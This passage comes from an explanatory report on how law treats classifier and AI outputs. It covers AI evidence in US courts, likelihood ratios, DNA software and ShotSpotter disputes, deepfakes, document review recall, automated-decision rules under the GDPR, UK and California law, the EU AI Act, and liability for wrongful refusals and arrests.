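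RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) summarises the guidance's recommendations: clear accountability for each model, effective challenge by people independent of it, oversight of outside suppliers, and documentation throughout the model's life. The manager who owns a fraud classifier would have to know what the bank uses its scores for and whether they still work. A validator who didn't build the classifier would test the manager's claims, even if the bank had bought the software.

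How much this protects customers depends on what the validator is willing to question. A validator who checked only whether MiDAS averaged wages correctly would have found nothing wrong. To find the flaw, they would have had to ask whether averaged wages could show fraud at all. With the retailer's classifier, they would have to ask where the fraud labels came from, because a test against analysts' past decisions would count 102 honest customers as correctly detected fraud.

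RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation as saying that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still criticise a bank if poor control of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law, as KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains. The guidance would not cover an AI agent that replaced a bank's fraud classifier, though the regulators plan to ask for information about such systems.

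## Classifier outputs as legal evidence

Suppose the hypothetical bank refuses an applicant whose passport scored 0.93 for "forged" and reports the case to the police. Detectives could use the score as a lead, an expert could base an opinion partly on it, or a jury could see it as an exhibit. US law applies a different test to each use, and the test for an exhibit can be the easiest to pass in court.

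### Lead, expert opinion or exhibit

A score used as a lead only has to justify further investigation. At the bank's base rate, a score of 0.93 means about a 12% chance of forgery, which is enough for a call to the passport office but not for an arrest. If the office replies that it never issued the passport, prosecutors can rely on its records and do not need to present the score to the jury.

Suppose instead that a forensic document examiner runs the classifier and testifies that the passport is forged. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the prosecution to show that the examiner's testimony is probably reliable. The testimony must rest on enough facts or data, and the examiner must have used reliable methods and applied them reliably to this passport. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in Daubert v. Merrell Dow, judges have also asked whether anyone has tested the method,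 what its error rate is and whether other experts accept it. These questions apply to the classifier as well as the examiner. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules, confirms in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that Rule 702 covers AI that an expert uses to reach a conclusion.

The prosecution could also print out the bank's screen and call the employee who reviewed the application. The employee can confirm that the printout is genuine but may not know how the classifier works. Furman describes a similar witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system, and says Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply to such evidence. A party may be able to replace the witness with a written certificate. According to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), AI output in civil cases usually has to pass only the tests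 of relevance and authenticity, without a real hearing on reliability.

To authenticate an item, a party usually needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party claims it is. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate a computer's output by showing that the system produces an accurate result, which sounds like a test of reliability. An authentic printout can still record a wrong answer, and *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that the rule's wording confuses authenticity with reliability.

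*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an abstract by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who thinks American evidence rules mostly cope with AI but have a gap when the witness isn't an expert. In his example, no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

### Likelihood ratios

The bank's 12% isn't the right number for a jury either, because it depends on how many of the bank's applicants submit forgeries. The jury has other evidence about this applicant, so it needs to know how far the score should change its mind. The likelihood ratio measures this by comparing how probable the evidence $E$ would be under the prosecution's explanation, $H_p$, and under the defence's, $H_d$:

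$$LR = \frac{P(E \mid H_p)}{P(E \mid H_d)}$$

The classifier flags 95% of forgeries and 2% of genuine documents, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. A score of around 0.90 is weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 9, as found in the earlier base-rate correction. A face-matching score of "85%" can't be converted to a likelihood ratio until someone measures how often same-person pairs and different-person pairs get that score.

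To combine the ratio with the other evidence, the jury would multiply it by the odds it had reached beforehand:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times LR$$

Suppose 10,001 people could have left a bloodstain at a crime scene, and nothing yet distinguishes the suspect from the other 10,000. The prior odds that the suspect left it are 1 to 10,000. A DNA test then gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000:

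$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 1{,}000 = \frac{1}{10}$$

Odds of 1 to 10 are a probability of 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the person who left the stain is certain to match and 1 in 1,000 other people match by chance, about ten of the other 10,000 people would also match. The suspect is therefore one of about 11 people whom the evidence fits equally well.

A prosecutor who told the jury that a likelihood ratio of 1,000 makes the suspect 99.9% likely to be guilty would be committing the prosecutor's fallacy. The 1 in 1,000 is the chance that an innocent person matches, whereas the chance that a person who matches is innocent is about 91% in this example. The defence can make the opposite mistake by arguing that the test is worthless because there are ten other possible matches. The test has ruled out nearly everyone in the original group, and other evidence may distinguish the suspect from those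 who remain. If a witness's evidence had a likelihood ratio of 100 and was independent of the DNA, the odds of guilt would rise to 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%.

Even then, 91% is the probability that the suspect left the stain. The suspect may have cut a hand there a week before the crime, so the jury still has to decide how the blood got there.

### DNA software

Experts can often calculate a likelihood ratio for a clean DNA sample from one person without much dispute. A sample from a gun that three people have touched is harder to interpret, because it mixes their DNA, some of it in tiny amounts, and parts of a profile may be missing. Probabilistic genotyping programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele model these effects and compare how well the suspect plus two unknown people would explain the mixture with how well three unknown people would. An analyst usually has to decide how many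 people contributed, so the ratio depends partly on human judgement.

A laboratory can check whether the ratios are too high by testing people who definitely didn't contribute to a sample. If the model is right, the average likelihood ratio among such people is 1. No more than one in $x$ of them can then have a ratio of $x$ or above, because otherwise the average would be higher than 1:

$$P(LR \ge x \mid H_d) \le \frac{1}{x}$$

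So no more than about 100 of 100,000 known non-contributors should get a ratio of 1,000 or above. If 500 do, the program exaggerates the evidence. This check is practical for ratios in the thousands but much less practical for the far larger ratios that experts often report in court.

In United States v. Gissantaner, a federal gun case from Michigan, STRmix reported a ratio of 49 million, although only about 7% of the DNA in the mixture was attributed to the defendant. The trial judge excluded the result as unreliable. A federal appeals court reversed in 2021, citing published tests of the program and its wide use by other laboratories. In a 2016 New York murder case, however, a judge excluded STRmix results because the local police laboratory hadn't validated the program for its own use.

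Defence lawyers also want to read the source code. Developers answer that the code is a trade secret and that testing a program is a better way to find out whether it works than reading its code. In State v. Pickett (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence access to TrueAllele's code under a protective order, so that defence experts could examine the code without making it public.

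New York City's own DNA program shows why testing may not be enough. After a federal judge gave the defence access to the code, a defence expert found an undisclosed function that discarded some data. The laboratory said the change didn't affect the soundness of its method. But a validation study covers only the version tested, and without the code or a complete list of changes, the defence can't tell whether that version produced the number in court.

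Reading the code has limits too. An expert could find every line correct and still not know how accurate the program is on mixtures where a suspect's DNA makes up 7% of the total. Code review and testing find different faults, so a defendant has good reason to ask for both.

The expert who presents the number must be able to defend the choices behind it. In Smith v. Arizona (2024), the Supreme Court held that a prosecution expert may not pass on an absent analyst's findings as the basis for an opinion if those findings are testimonial hearsay (roughly, statements made for use in a prosecution). Lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on such findings without describing them, but Furman reports that most appear to forbid this. If the analyst who chose the number of contributors has left the laboratory, the prosecution's safest course is probably to have the testifying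 expert repeat the analysis.

### A changed label in Chicago

In 2020, Chicago police arrested Michael Williams for the murder of Safarian Herring, who was fatally shot in Williams's car. Williams said that someone in another car had fired. Prosecutors argued that Williams had shot Herring from inside the car. They relied on silent video and an alert from ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects and locates gunfire.

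Williams's lawyers said in a motion that ShotSpotter's software had first classified the sound as a firework, and that a company reviewer changed the label to a gunshot. They said another employee later changed the reported address to one about a mile away, near where a camera had filmed Williams's car. The lawyers asked the judge to examine whether the method was scientifically sound. Prosecutors withdrew the ShotSpotter evidence instead of defending it. In July 2021, the judge dismissed the case at the prosecutors' request because there was insufficient evidence. Williams had spent nearly a year in jail.

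ShotSpotter denied altering evidence to help the police. It said its reviewers routinely check the software's labels before an alert goes out, and that the later change corrected the address to match the location its sensors had identified all along. Because prosecutors withdrew the evidence, no court decided whether the changes were right.

The reviewer may well have been right about the sound, since people can recognise patterns that software misses. A company that employs reviewers presumably wants them to overrule the software sometimes. But once a reviewer changes the label, the software's error rate no longer applies to that evidence. The court needs to know how often reviewers are right when they change "firework" to "gunshot". The error rate for all alerts could be low even if reviewers were often wrong about the few they changed.

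ShotSpotter's overall error rate is hard to establish. The company has advertised an accuracy of 97%, but that figure depends on police customers reporting mistakes, and officers who find nothing at the scene may not report one. Chicago's inspector general found in 2021 that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime after only about 9% of some 50,000 alerts. The other 91% were not necessarily false alarms, because a person can fire a gun and leave before the police arrive. A jury could not use either figure to determine how likely it was that a particular sound was a gunshot.

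The alert may also have been weak evidence for the prosecution's theory even if the label was correct. The system is designed to detect gunfire outdoors, and prosecutors said Williams had fired inside a car. To calculate a likelihood ratio, an expert would have to estimate how often the microphones detect a shot fired inside a car and how often they detect one fired from a passing car. If the alert was equally likely in both cases, it couldn't help the jury choose between Williams's account and the prosecution's.

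If the company had kept the original recording and a log of every change, the defence could have asked a new reviewer to classify the sound without seeing the earlier labels. The defence could also have checked whether the sensor data supported the second address.

### Proposed Rule 707

The federal committee drafted Rule 707 to close the gap for AI evidence offered without an expert. The version it published in August 2025 applied to "machine-generated evidence" that would have to satisfy Rule 702 if a witness gave it as testimony. A court could admit such evidence without an expert only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The draft exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers and scales.

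The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments on the rule. Many critics thought it was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, includes a computer printout. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice feared that courts would apply the new test to location data and surveillance footage, which courts now routinely admit. Others warned that the cost of experts would favour wealthy litigants.

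The Justice Department, the only committee member to vote against publishing the draft, argued that existing rules already cover relevant evidence. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that other lawyers have warned that judges are already accepting AI evidence at face value. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also told the committee that the problem exists now, especially in criminal cases.

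The committee rewrote the draft rule in May 2026, and Furman's report gives the new text. The draft covers evidence that is "a product of artificial intelligence" and that a party offers without an expert, if Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence from a witness. The party must show that the evidence meets Rule 702's requirements. This ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, but in exceptional circumstances the court may accept other proof. The party must also give the other side reasonable notice. Using wording from a 2020 statute, the draft defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set.

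Under the accompanying note, a judge assessing the bank's 0.93 would ask whether the training documents resembled this applicant's passport, whether anyone had tested the classifier on similar phone photographs, and whether people independent of the developer had evaluated it. The judge would also ask what records the system keeps and whether someone could reproduce the score. Courts should usually exclude results if nobody can explain how the system reaches them, but the party offering them can overcome this with an expert who describes the training and the validation studies that show a low error rate. This exception matters for neural networks, whose individual results are often hard to explain.

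A weakness of the draft is that a party might need an expert to persuade the judge to admit the output, but could then show it to the jury without one. The jury would see the score but not hear anyone cross-examined about it. The note suggests telling jurors that machine output can be wrong, but that instruction is a poor substitute for hearing how often the system is wrong on documents like the one at issue.

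The new wording hasn't settled the argument over scope. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts at a committee meeting in Boston on 15 October struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, had suggested "computer-generated conclusions" as a more precise term for the original draft. Her term has the advantage of also covering older programs that can be wrong, whether or not anyone calls them AI. Michigan's averaging of wages, for example, produced thousands of unfounded fraud findings without machine learning.

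Bellin would instead use the hearsay rule, which generally excludes statements made outside court because the other side can't question the person who made them. The committee thinks the rule is unlikely to apply, since nobody could cross-examine the AI even if the court required it to be present. The committee's report treats unreliable AI as closer to an unreliable expert.

As of December 2026, Rule 707 was still a proposal. The committee didn't recommend it in May and said the revised version would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated then that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by 3 November officials were moving towards shelving the project. For now, a lawyer who objects to an unexplained score has to use the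 existing rules, for example by arguing that the witness is giving an expert opinion without being an expert.

### Detector scores in court

Rule 707 is meant for evidence that everyone agrees came from AI, which Grossman and Grimm (2025) call acknowledged in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence*. They call evidence unacknowledged when the parties dispute whether AI generated it, as with a suspected deepfake recording. A deepfake detector's score is acknowledged AI output, even though the recording it evaluates is in dispute.

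An expert who relies on a detector has to satisfy Rule 702. This will often be difficult, because detectors do much worse on new material than on benchmarks. The expert would need error rates for files like the disputed one, at the threshold used in the case. If the developer refuses to reveal training data or validation studies, the other side can argue that the expert hasn't shown the method to be reliable.

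Suppose an expert does have suitable error rates, and they equal those of the best system in the 2026 test of images that had circulated online. That system caught 60% of fakes and flagged just under 2% of genuine photographs, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of at least 30. A flag that strong would make an image more likely fake than genuine if the prior probability that it was fake was above about 3%. If a detector caught 67% of fakes but flagged 33% of genuine photographs, the ratio would be only 2, and the prior probability would have to be above 33%.

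A result of "genuine" is much weaker evidence, even from the better system. That system passes 98% of genuine photographs but also 40% of fakes, so a genuine photograph is only about two and a half times as likely to pass as a fake. A pass therefore does not prove that a photograph is authentic.

A judge may be able to consider a score that the jury never sees, because the rules of evidence, apart from those on privilege, generally don't bind a judge who is deciding whether evidence is admissible. A detector's score could help persuade the judge to examine a recording more closely. The judge would still have to interpret the score and decide how much weight to give it.

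### Whether deepfakes need new rules

Grossman and Grimm argue for new rules because anyone can now make convincing fakes cheaply. They worry that the low test for authenticity could let a jury see a fake before anyone has established whether it is real. One of their examples is a recording that seemed to show a Maryland school principal making racist and antisemitic remarks. The school put him on leave and he received death threats, but investigators later concluded that the school's athletic director had faked the recording.

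The committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) that it could adopt if fakes become a serious problem. A party that calls an item an AI fabrication would have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. Suppose a witness recognises the defendant's voice, but other evidence leads the judge to put the chance that the recording is genuine at 35%. The judge might admit the recording under the ordinary test, because a reasonable jury could believe the witness, but would exclude it under the draft rule.

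In *"Deepfakes" in the Courtroom* (2020), Riana Pfefferkorn argued that courts have long experience with forged evidence and that the existing rules are adequate. In *Deepest Fakes* (2026), Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky reach a similar conclusion, although they expect fakes that no person or software can distinguish from genuine recordings. For that reason, they think it is a mistake to build a legal response around detectors. They compare such fakes to lying witnesses and doctored photographs, which courts handle by letting each side challenge the other's evidence and by looking at its context. They also expect jurors to become more sceptical of recordings.

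Technology companies have since given some support to their premise. N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA Sobre el Riesgo* reports that Shira Anderson, a policy adviser at OpenAI, told the committee in October 2026 that she didn't think there would be a scientific way to detect AI images in the future. If she is right, a challenger will have to rely on context to pass the first step of Rule 901(c), for instance by showing that the defendant was somewhere else when the recording was supposedly made.

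The Maryland recording can support either side. Investigators traced the email that spread the recording back to a server connected to the athletic director, which is the kind of contextual evidence Diamantis and colleagues have in mind. Forensic experts also found traces of AI generation. But the investigation took months, and a defendant with an overworked lawyer may not get such an investigation.

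Courts also have limited resources. Blakes' *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026) describes Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield, in which a California judge noticed that the plaintiffs' videos had robotic speech and mouth movements that didn't match the words. The judge dismissed the case permanently but had "lingering suspicions" about many other exhibits, and said the court lacked the time, money and expertise to investigate them all. The judge caught clumsy fakes under existing rules, but more convincing ones might have gone unnoticed.

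Existing methods seem to work better against false claims that genuine evidence is fake. In a Canadian case, R. v. Flett, the accused said that Snapchat videos showing them with a handgun were deepfakes. The court rejected this claim, partly because of testimony that the people in the videos looked as the accused did when police arrested them. Rule 901(c) would discourage such claims by requiring some supporting evidence first, but the Canadian court rejected this one without such a rule.

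The committee is waiting mainly because it has seen few cases. In a survey by the courts' research body, only 15 of 931 judges (1.6%) had dealt with a deepfake challenge. This is good evidence that disputes about deepfakes are still rare, but weak evidence that deepfakes themselves are rare, because the survey leaves out any that nobody questioned. Holding a draft in reserve is reasonable if the committee can act quickly when disputes become common, but it may not be able to, given how long Rule 707 has taken.

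### Document review with a known error rate

Lawyers have long used another kind of classifier whose mistakes they can estimate and agree to tolerate. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a company may have far more emails than its lawyers can read. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a classifier learns from those labels to rank the rest by likely relevance. Lawyers usually read from the top, and the classifier keeps learning from their decisions. They stop when they are finding few relevant documents, and leave the rest unread.

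Suppose a customer sues the invented bank over a wrongful refusal and asks for every email about the forgery classifier. The bank has 500,000 emails. Its lawyers read the 40,000 highest-ranked ones, find 16,000 relevant emails and discard the remaining 460,000. To estimate what they have missed, they read a random sample of 2,300 discarded emails and find 20 relevant ones. That is 0.87%, which implies about 4,000 relevant emails in the whole discarded set. The estimated recall, the share of all relevant emails that the lawyers found, is

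$$\text{recall} = \frac{16{,}000}{16{,}000 + 4{,}000} = 80\%$$

The bank could truthfully say that over 99% of the discarded emails were irrelevant, but it would still have missed one relevant email in five. Because the estimate of recall, the share of relevant emails found, depends on only 20 emails, the true figure could plausibly range from about 72% to 87%. The estimate also depends on the people who read the sample, who may be reluctant to call a discarded email relevant if they want the search to end.

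The lawyer then has to sign the bank's response. By signing, the lawyer certifies under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that, after reasonable inquiry, they believe the response follows the rules, has no improper purpose and isn't unreasonable. A court must penalise a violation that has no substantial justification. The signature doesn't guarantee that the bank has found every relevant email. In Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe (2012), an early decision approving this kind of review, opponents argued that no lawyer could certify such a search as complete. Judge Andrew Peck replied that the rule requires completeness for a different category of disclosures, and that a response to a document request has to be reasonable and proportionate.

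The two sides can therefore agree before the search begins on how to test it and roughly what recall to expect. Grossman, whom the court had appointed to oversee document disputes in a large antitrust case over chicken prices, set out such a test in a 2018 order. Reviewers had to recheck a mixed sample of documents without knowing how the software or earlier reviewers had classified them. The order treated a recall of about 70–80% as consistent with an adequate review, but not as sufficient proof of one.

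A recall of 80% is easier to accept because people reading every document also miss many relevant ones, and reading 500,000 emails could cost more than the lawsuit is worth. Lawyers can also check for the classifier's mistakes by reading a sample of the emails, whereas nobody can go back to see what caused a bang that a microphone recorded in Chicago. If the sample reveals a problem, the court can order the bank to search again before trial.

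Recall gives every relevant email equal weight, though. The 4,000 missed emails might be duplicates and meeting invitations, or they might include the only one in which a manager admits that the scores were never calibrated. The lawyers should therefore read the 20 relevant emails in the sample. If several concern calibration, the bank should search again for emails on that subject, even if both sides agreed that 80% recall was enough.

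## Whom the law holds responsible

A rule defines what a lawyer certifies by signing a response to a document request, but no such rule covers the invented bank's reviewer who signs a refusal. The review can still change which laws apply to the bank. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local-government technology office and the law firm Shoosmiths, identifies two legal roles for human review in the UK. Review helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated" and therefore subject to special rules, and it can be a duty under data protection law. Who pays for a wrong decision is a separate question, and often nobody does.

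### When human review counts

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

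This rule can also cover a company that only supplies scores and leaves the final decision to its customers. The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned a woman known as OQ, whom a lender had turned down. SCHUFA, the German credit agency that scored her, told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the decisions. The court reasoned that if this were accepted, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, because it hadn't made a decision, and the lender couldn't explain it, because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

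The legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this conclusion depends on the German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The same score could therefore count as a decision at one bank but only as information at another. The CJEU did not set a percentage for "almost all", but the invented bank's refusal rates are well below it. Its reviewers refuse 125 of the 293 flagged applicants (43%), and only about 55% of the 170 with the highest scores. Under the policy that weighted a wrong refusal at 50, however, the bank would refuse those 170 people without any review, and Article 22 would clearly apply.

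SCHUFA decided for itself why and how to score people, which makes it a "controller" under the GDPR. A software supplier that checks passports only on a bank's instructions is usually a "processor". In that case, a court would probably treat an automated refusal as the bank's own decision, even if nobody at the bank understands the score.

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million for breaking the rule, in a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, which coordinates Europe's data protection authorities. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and made some deactivations permanent if the ratings stayed low. Uber has appealed, and no court has made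 a final ruling. According to Biçer (2026), in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*, the company calls the fine disproportionate and says that people now take part in these decisions.

The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU but has replaced it. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act lifts the prohibition on most such decisions, but the organisation must tell the people affected about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

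The UK rule is stricter for sensitive data, which includes biometric data that identifies someone. To make a decision based on that data without meaningful human involvement, an organisation needs either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contractual or legal reason for the decision. A British bank that provided the safeguards could therefore refuse people automatically because of a forgery score, but it would find it harder to do so because their selfie didn't match their passport.

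The same section sets a weaker test of human involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as automated only if no person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the outcome. If a reviewer could overrule the software but never looked at a file, the decision would not count as automated under this test, but it would under the one that applies to banks.

The UK's data regulator, the ICO, explains in *Meaningful human involvement* how it applies the test to recruitment. Someone must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Most employers told the ICO that their software only supported decisions. But the ICO found that managers often studied the high-scoring candidates and rejected the low-scoring ones after a glance or without looking at all. It treats those rejections as solely automated,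 even though a manager clicked the button to reject the candidate. Helping to design the scoring system doesn't count as meaningful involvement either, because that happened long before anyone applied.

The test therefore applies to each decision separately. If the bank's reviewers properly examined 60 of the 125 refused applications but confirmed the other 65 refusals without doing so, the bank made 65 automated decisions.

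The details aren't final. The ICO consulted on draft guidance until 29 May (ICO, 2026) and must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the code into account where it is relevant, but it probably won't take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still listed the code as forthcoming on 9 November.

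California's privacy regulator defines human review more concretely, in regulations that took effect in January 2026. Businesses that already use automated decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on those decisions. A human reviewer counts only if they know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it alongside any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Even after a long time on the file, a reviewer who thinks that a raw score of 0.93 means a 93% chance of forgery arguably fails the first condition.

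If the reviewer doesn't count, the business must give people notice and information about how the system works, and usually let them opt out or appeal to a person. The regulator's rules apply to decisions to provide or deny a bank account. But California's privacy statute exempts personal information already covered by a federal financial privacy law, so most bank applicants probably can't use these rights.

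### What an organisation must do

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 mainly concerns design. The developer must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

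Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, object that this approach assumes people can oversee algorithms effectively, although studies have found them poor at it. The face-matching experiments described earlier support the objection and suggest that awareness of automation bias may not protect a reviewer from it. Neither article limits how often reviewers may be wrong. A deployer could appoint trained reviewers, give them authority and keep logs without ever measuring how many honest people the reviewers refuse.

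Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes searching a database for a face from CCTV. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Maryland volunteers each accepted 19% of different-person pairs. By the formula given earlier for correlated errors, two people with the same accuracy would both accept a lookalike 3.6% of the time if their errors were unrelated, and about 8% of the time if the correlation were 0.3. The second check would remove more than half of the false identifications, but it would also reject more true matches. Each volunteer accepted only 70% of true matches, and two of them would both accept only 49–55%. Separate verification matters because a second person who knows the first one's verdict may simply follow it.

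EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for police, border and asylum authorities, so the rule may not apply to the searches that can do the most harm. Separately, police who search recorded images may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the search result. Detroit's police adopted a similar policy for arrests.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, public benefits and police biometrics. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

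The invented bank may never have to comply with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act's high-risk list covers software that assesses creditworthiness but excludes software that detects financial fraud, which seems to exclude the forgery classifier. The list also covers remote biometric identification but excludes one-to-one checks that confirm a claimed identity, so the selfie comparison doesn't seem to be high-risk either.

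The EU's money-laundering regulation will affect the bank more, because it requires meaningful human intervention from July 2027. Read literally, the requirement covers even the 9,707 applicants whom the bank accepts without anyone looking at their documents, and reviewing them all would eliminate the classifier's time savings. Regulators may accept something lighter for obviously low-risk applicants, but the bank can't assume they will.

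### Who pays for the harm

A regulator's fine doesn't compensate the people harmed. A driver who lost income because Uber's software deactivated their account would need to bring a separate claim, which Article 82 of the GDPR allows. The claimant must show that the organisation broke the regulation, that they suffered damage and that the breach caused it. The damage can be distress as well as financial loss.

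An organisation can't avoid liability just by blaming the reviewer. In GP v juris GmbH (2024), a lawyer kept receiving advertising from a legal database company after telling it to stop. The company blamed an employee for not following instructions. The CJEU held that this wasn't enough to free the company from liability, because an organisation must ensure that its staff follow its instructions. A bank that tells reviewers to question every score but gives them three hundred cases a day would have trouble blaming them for not doing so.

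Someone who can't show a breach of data protection law might sue for negligence. In English law and in most American states, they would have to show that the bank owed them a duty of care, that it was careless and that its carelessness caused a loss that the law recognises. The US judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known test of carelessness in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is careless if the burden of taking it, $B$, is less than the probability of harm, $P$, multiplied by the size of the loss, $L$:

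$$B < P \times L$$

At the invented bank, 32% of refusals are wrong. If a wrong refusal costs the applicant 1,000, asking the issuing authority about the passport before refusing would prevent an expected loss of 320. If asking costs 15, the bank is careless under Hand's test when it refuses people without asking. Courts don't apply the formula mechanically, but the expected loss here is much larger than the cost of asking.

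The duty of care is a bigger obstacle. Courts readily recognise a duty not to injure strangers but are much more reluctant to recognise a duty not to cause them purely financial loss. An applicant could argue that the bank took on responsibility for checking the document properly. The bank would answer that it made the check to protect itself and comply with the law. The bank would probably win that argument, and it would then not be liable in negligence even if it had been careless.

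If the reviewer did commit a legal wrong, the bank as employer would normally be liable too, provided the reviewer was doing their job at the time. This vicarious liability doesn't require any fault by the employer. It generally doesn't cover wrongs committed by independent contractors. In Barclays Bank v Various Claimants (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that the bank wasn't liable for alleged assaults by a self-employed doctor whom it had paid to examine job applicants. A bank that sends its reviews to an outside company may therefore avoid vicarious liability for that company's staff, but the bank usually remains responsible under data protection law because the company is acting on its behalf.

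The classifier's supplier often protects itself by contract. It may promise nothing about accuracy, as one supplier did in the case that led US regulators to impose a five-year ban on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid using facial recognition for surveillance. It may also cap its liability to the bank at a year's fees. Such terms can't bind an applicant who never agreed to them, but they matter when the bank has compensated someone and wants to recover the money from the supplier. English courts can strike out unreasonable exclusions in standard terms, but they tend to hold experienced businesses to the contracts they signed.

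The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives some people a direct claim against the developer. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so the developer is liable for harm from a defect, and the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. A court can presume a defect if the system's complexity makes proving it excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely. Member states must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products put on the market after that date. A classifier sold earlier may stay under the 1985 rules unless someone substantially modifies it.

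The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data that the person doesn't use for work. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, or discrimination or invasion of privacy by itself. Someone who developed depression after a false face match led to weeks in jail might have a claim, although the developer would point to instructions that warned police not to rely on the result alone. An applicant who lost 1,000 because a bank refused them would have no claim under the directive.

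In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people whose claims depend on proving fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. People who suffer only financial loss must therefore rely on the GDPR and on national negligence rules.

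### Claims against the police

Under Section 1983, a federal statute, Americans can sue local officials who violate their constitutional rights. An arrest without probable cause is such a violation. Someone arrested because of a false face match may therefore have a claim, but two legal doctrines make such claims hard to win.

Qualified immunity protects an officer unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established. An officer who first obtained a warrant has even stronger protection. Under Malley v. Briggs (1986), that officer is liable only if no reasonably competent officer would have thought the evidence sufficient for a warrant. An officer with a face match and a witness who picked the suspect out of a line-up can plausibly argue that the evidence was sufficient, even though the line-up was contaminated. The suspect's claim against the officer is stronger if the officer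 deliberately or recklessly misled the judge, for instance by describing a similarity score as the chance that the police had the right man.

The city that employs the officer has no such immunity, but it isn't vicariously liable under this statute as a private employer would be. Under Monell v. Department of Social Services (1978), the person must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. Poor training can qualify, but only if the city was deliberately indifferent to the danger.

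A police department's written rule against relying on a match alone can protect the city, because an officer who ignores the rule isn't carrying out city policy. The officer may still have immunity. An innocent person could then show that the arrest was baseless and still recover nothing from either, unless they proved that officers broke the rule so routinely that breaking it had become the custom. Some people get money or reforms without a final judgment, as those who settled with Detroit did.

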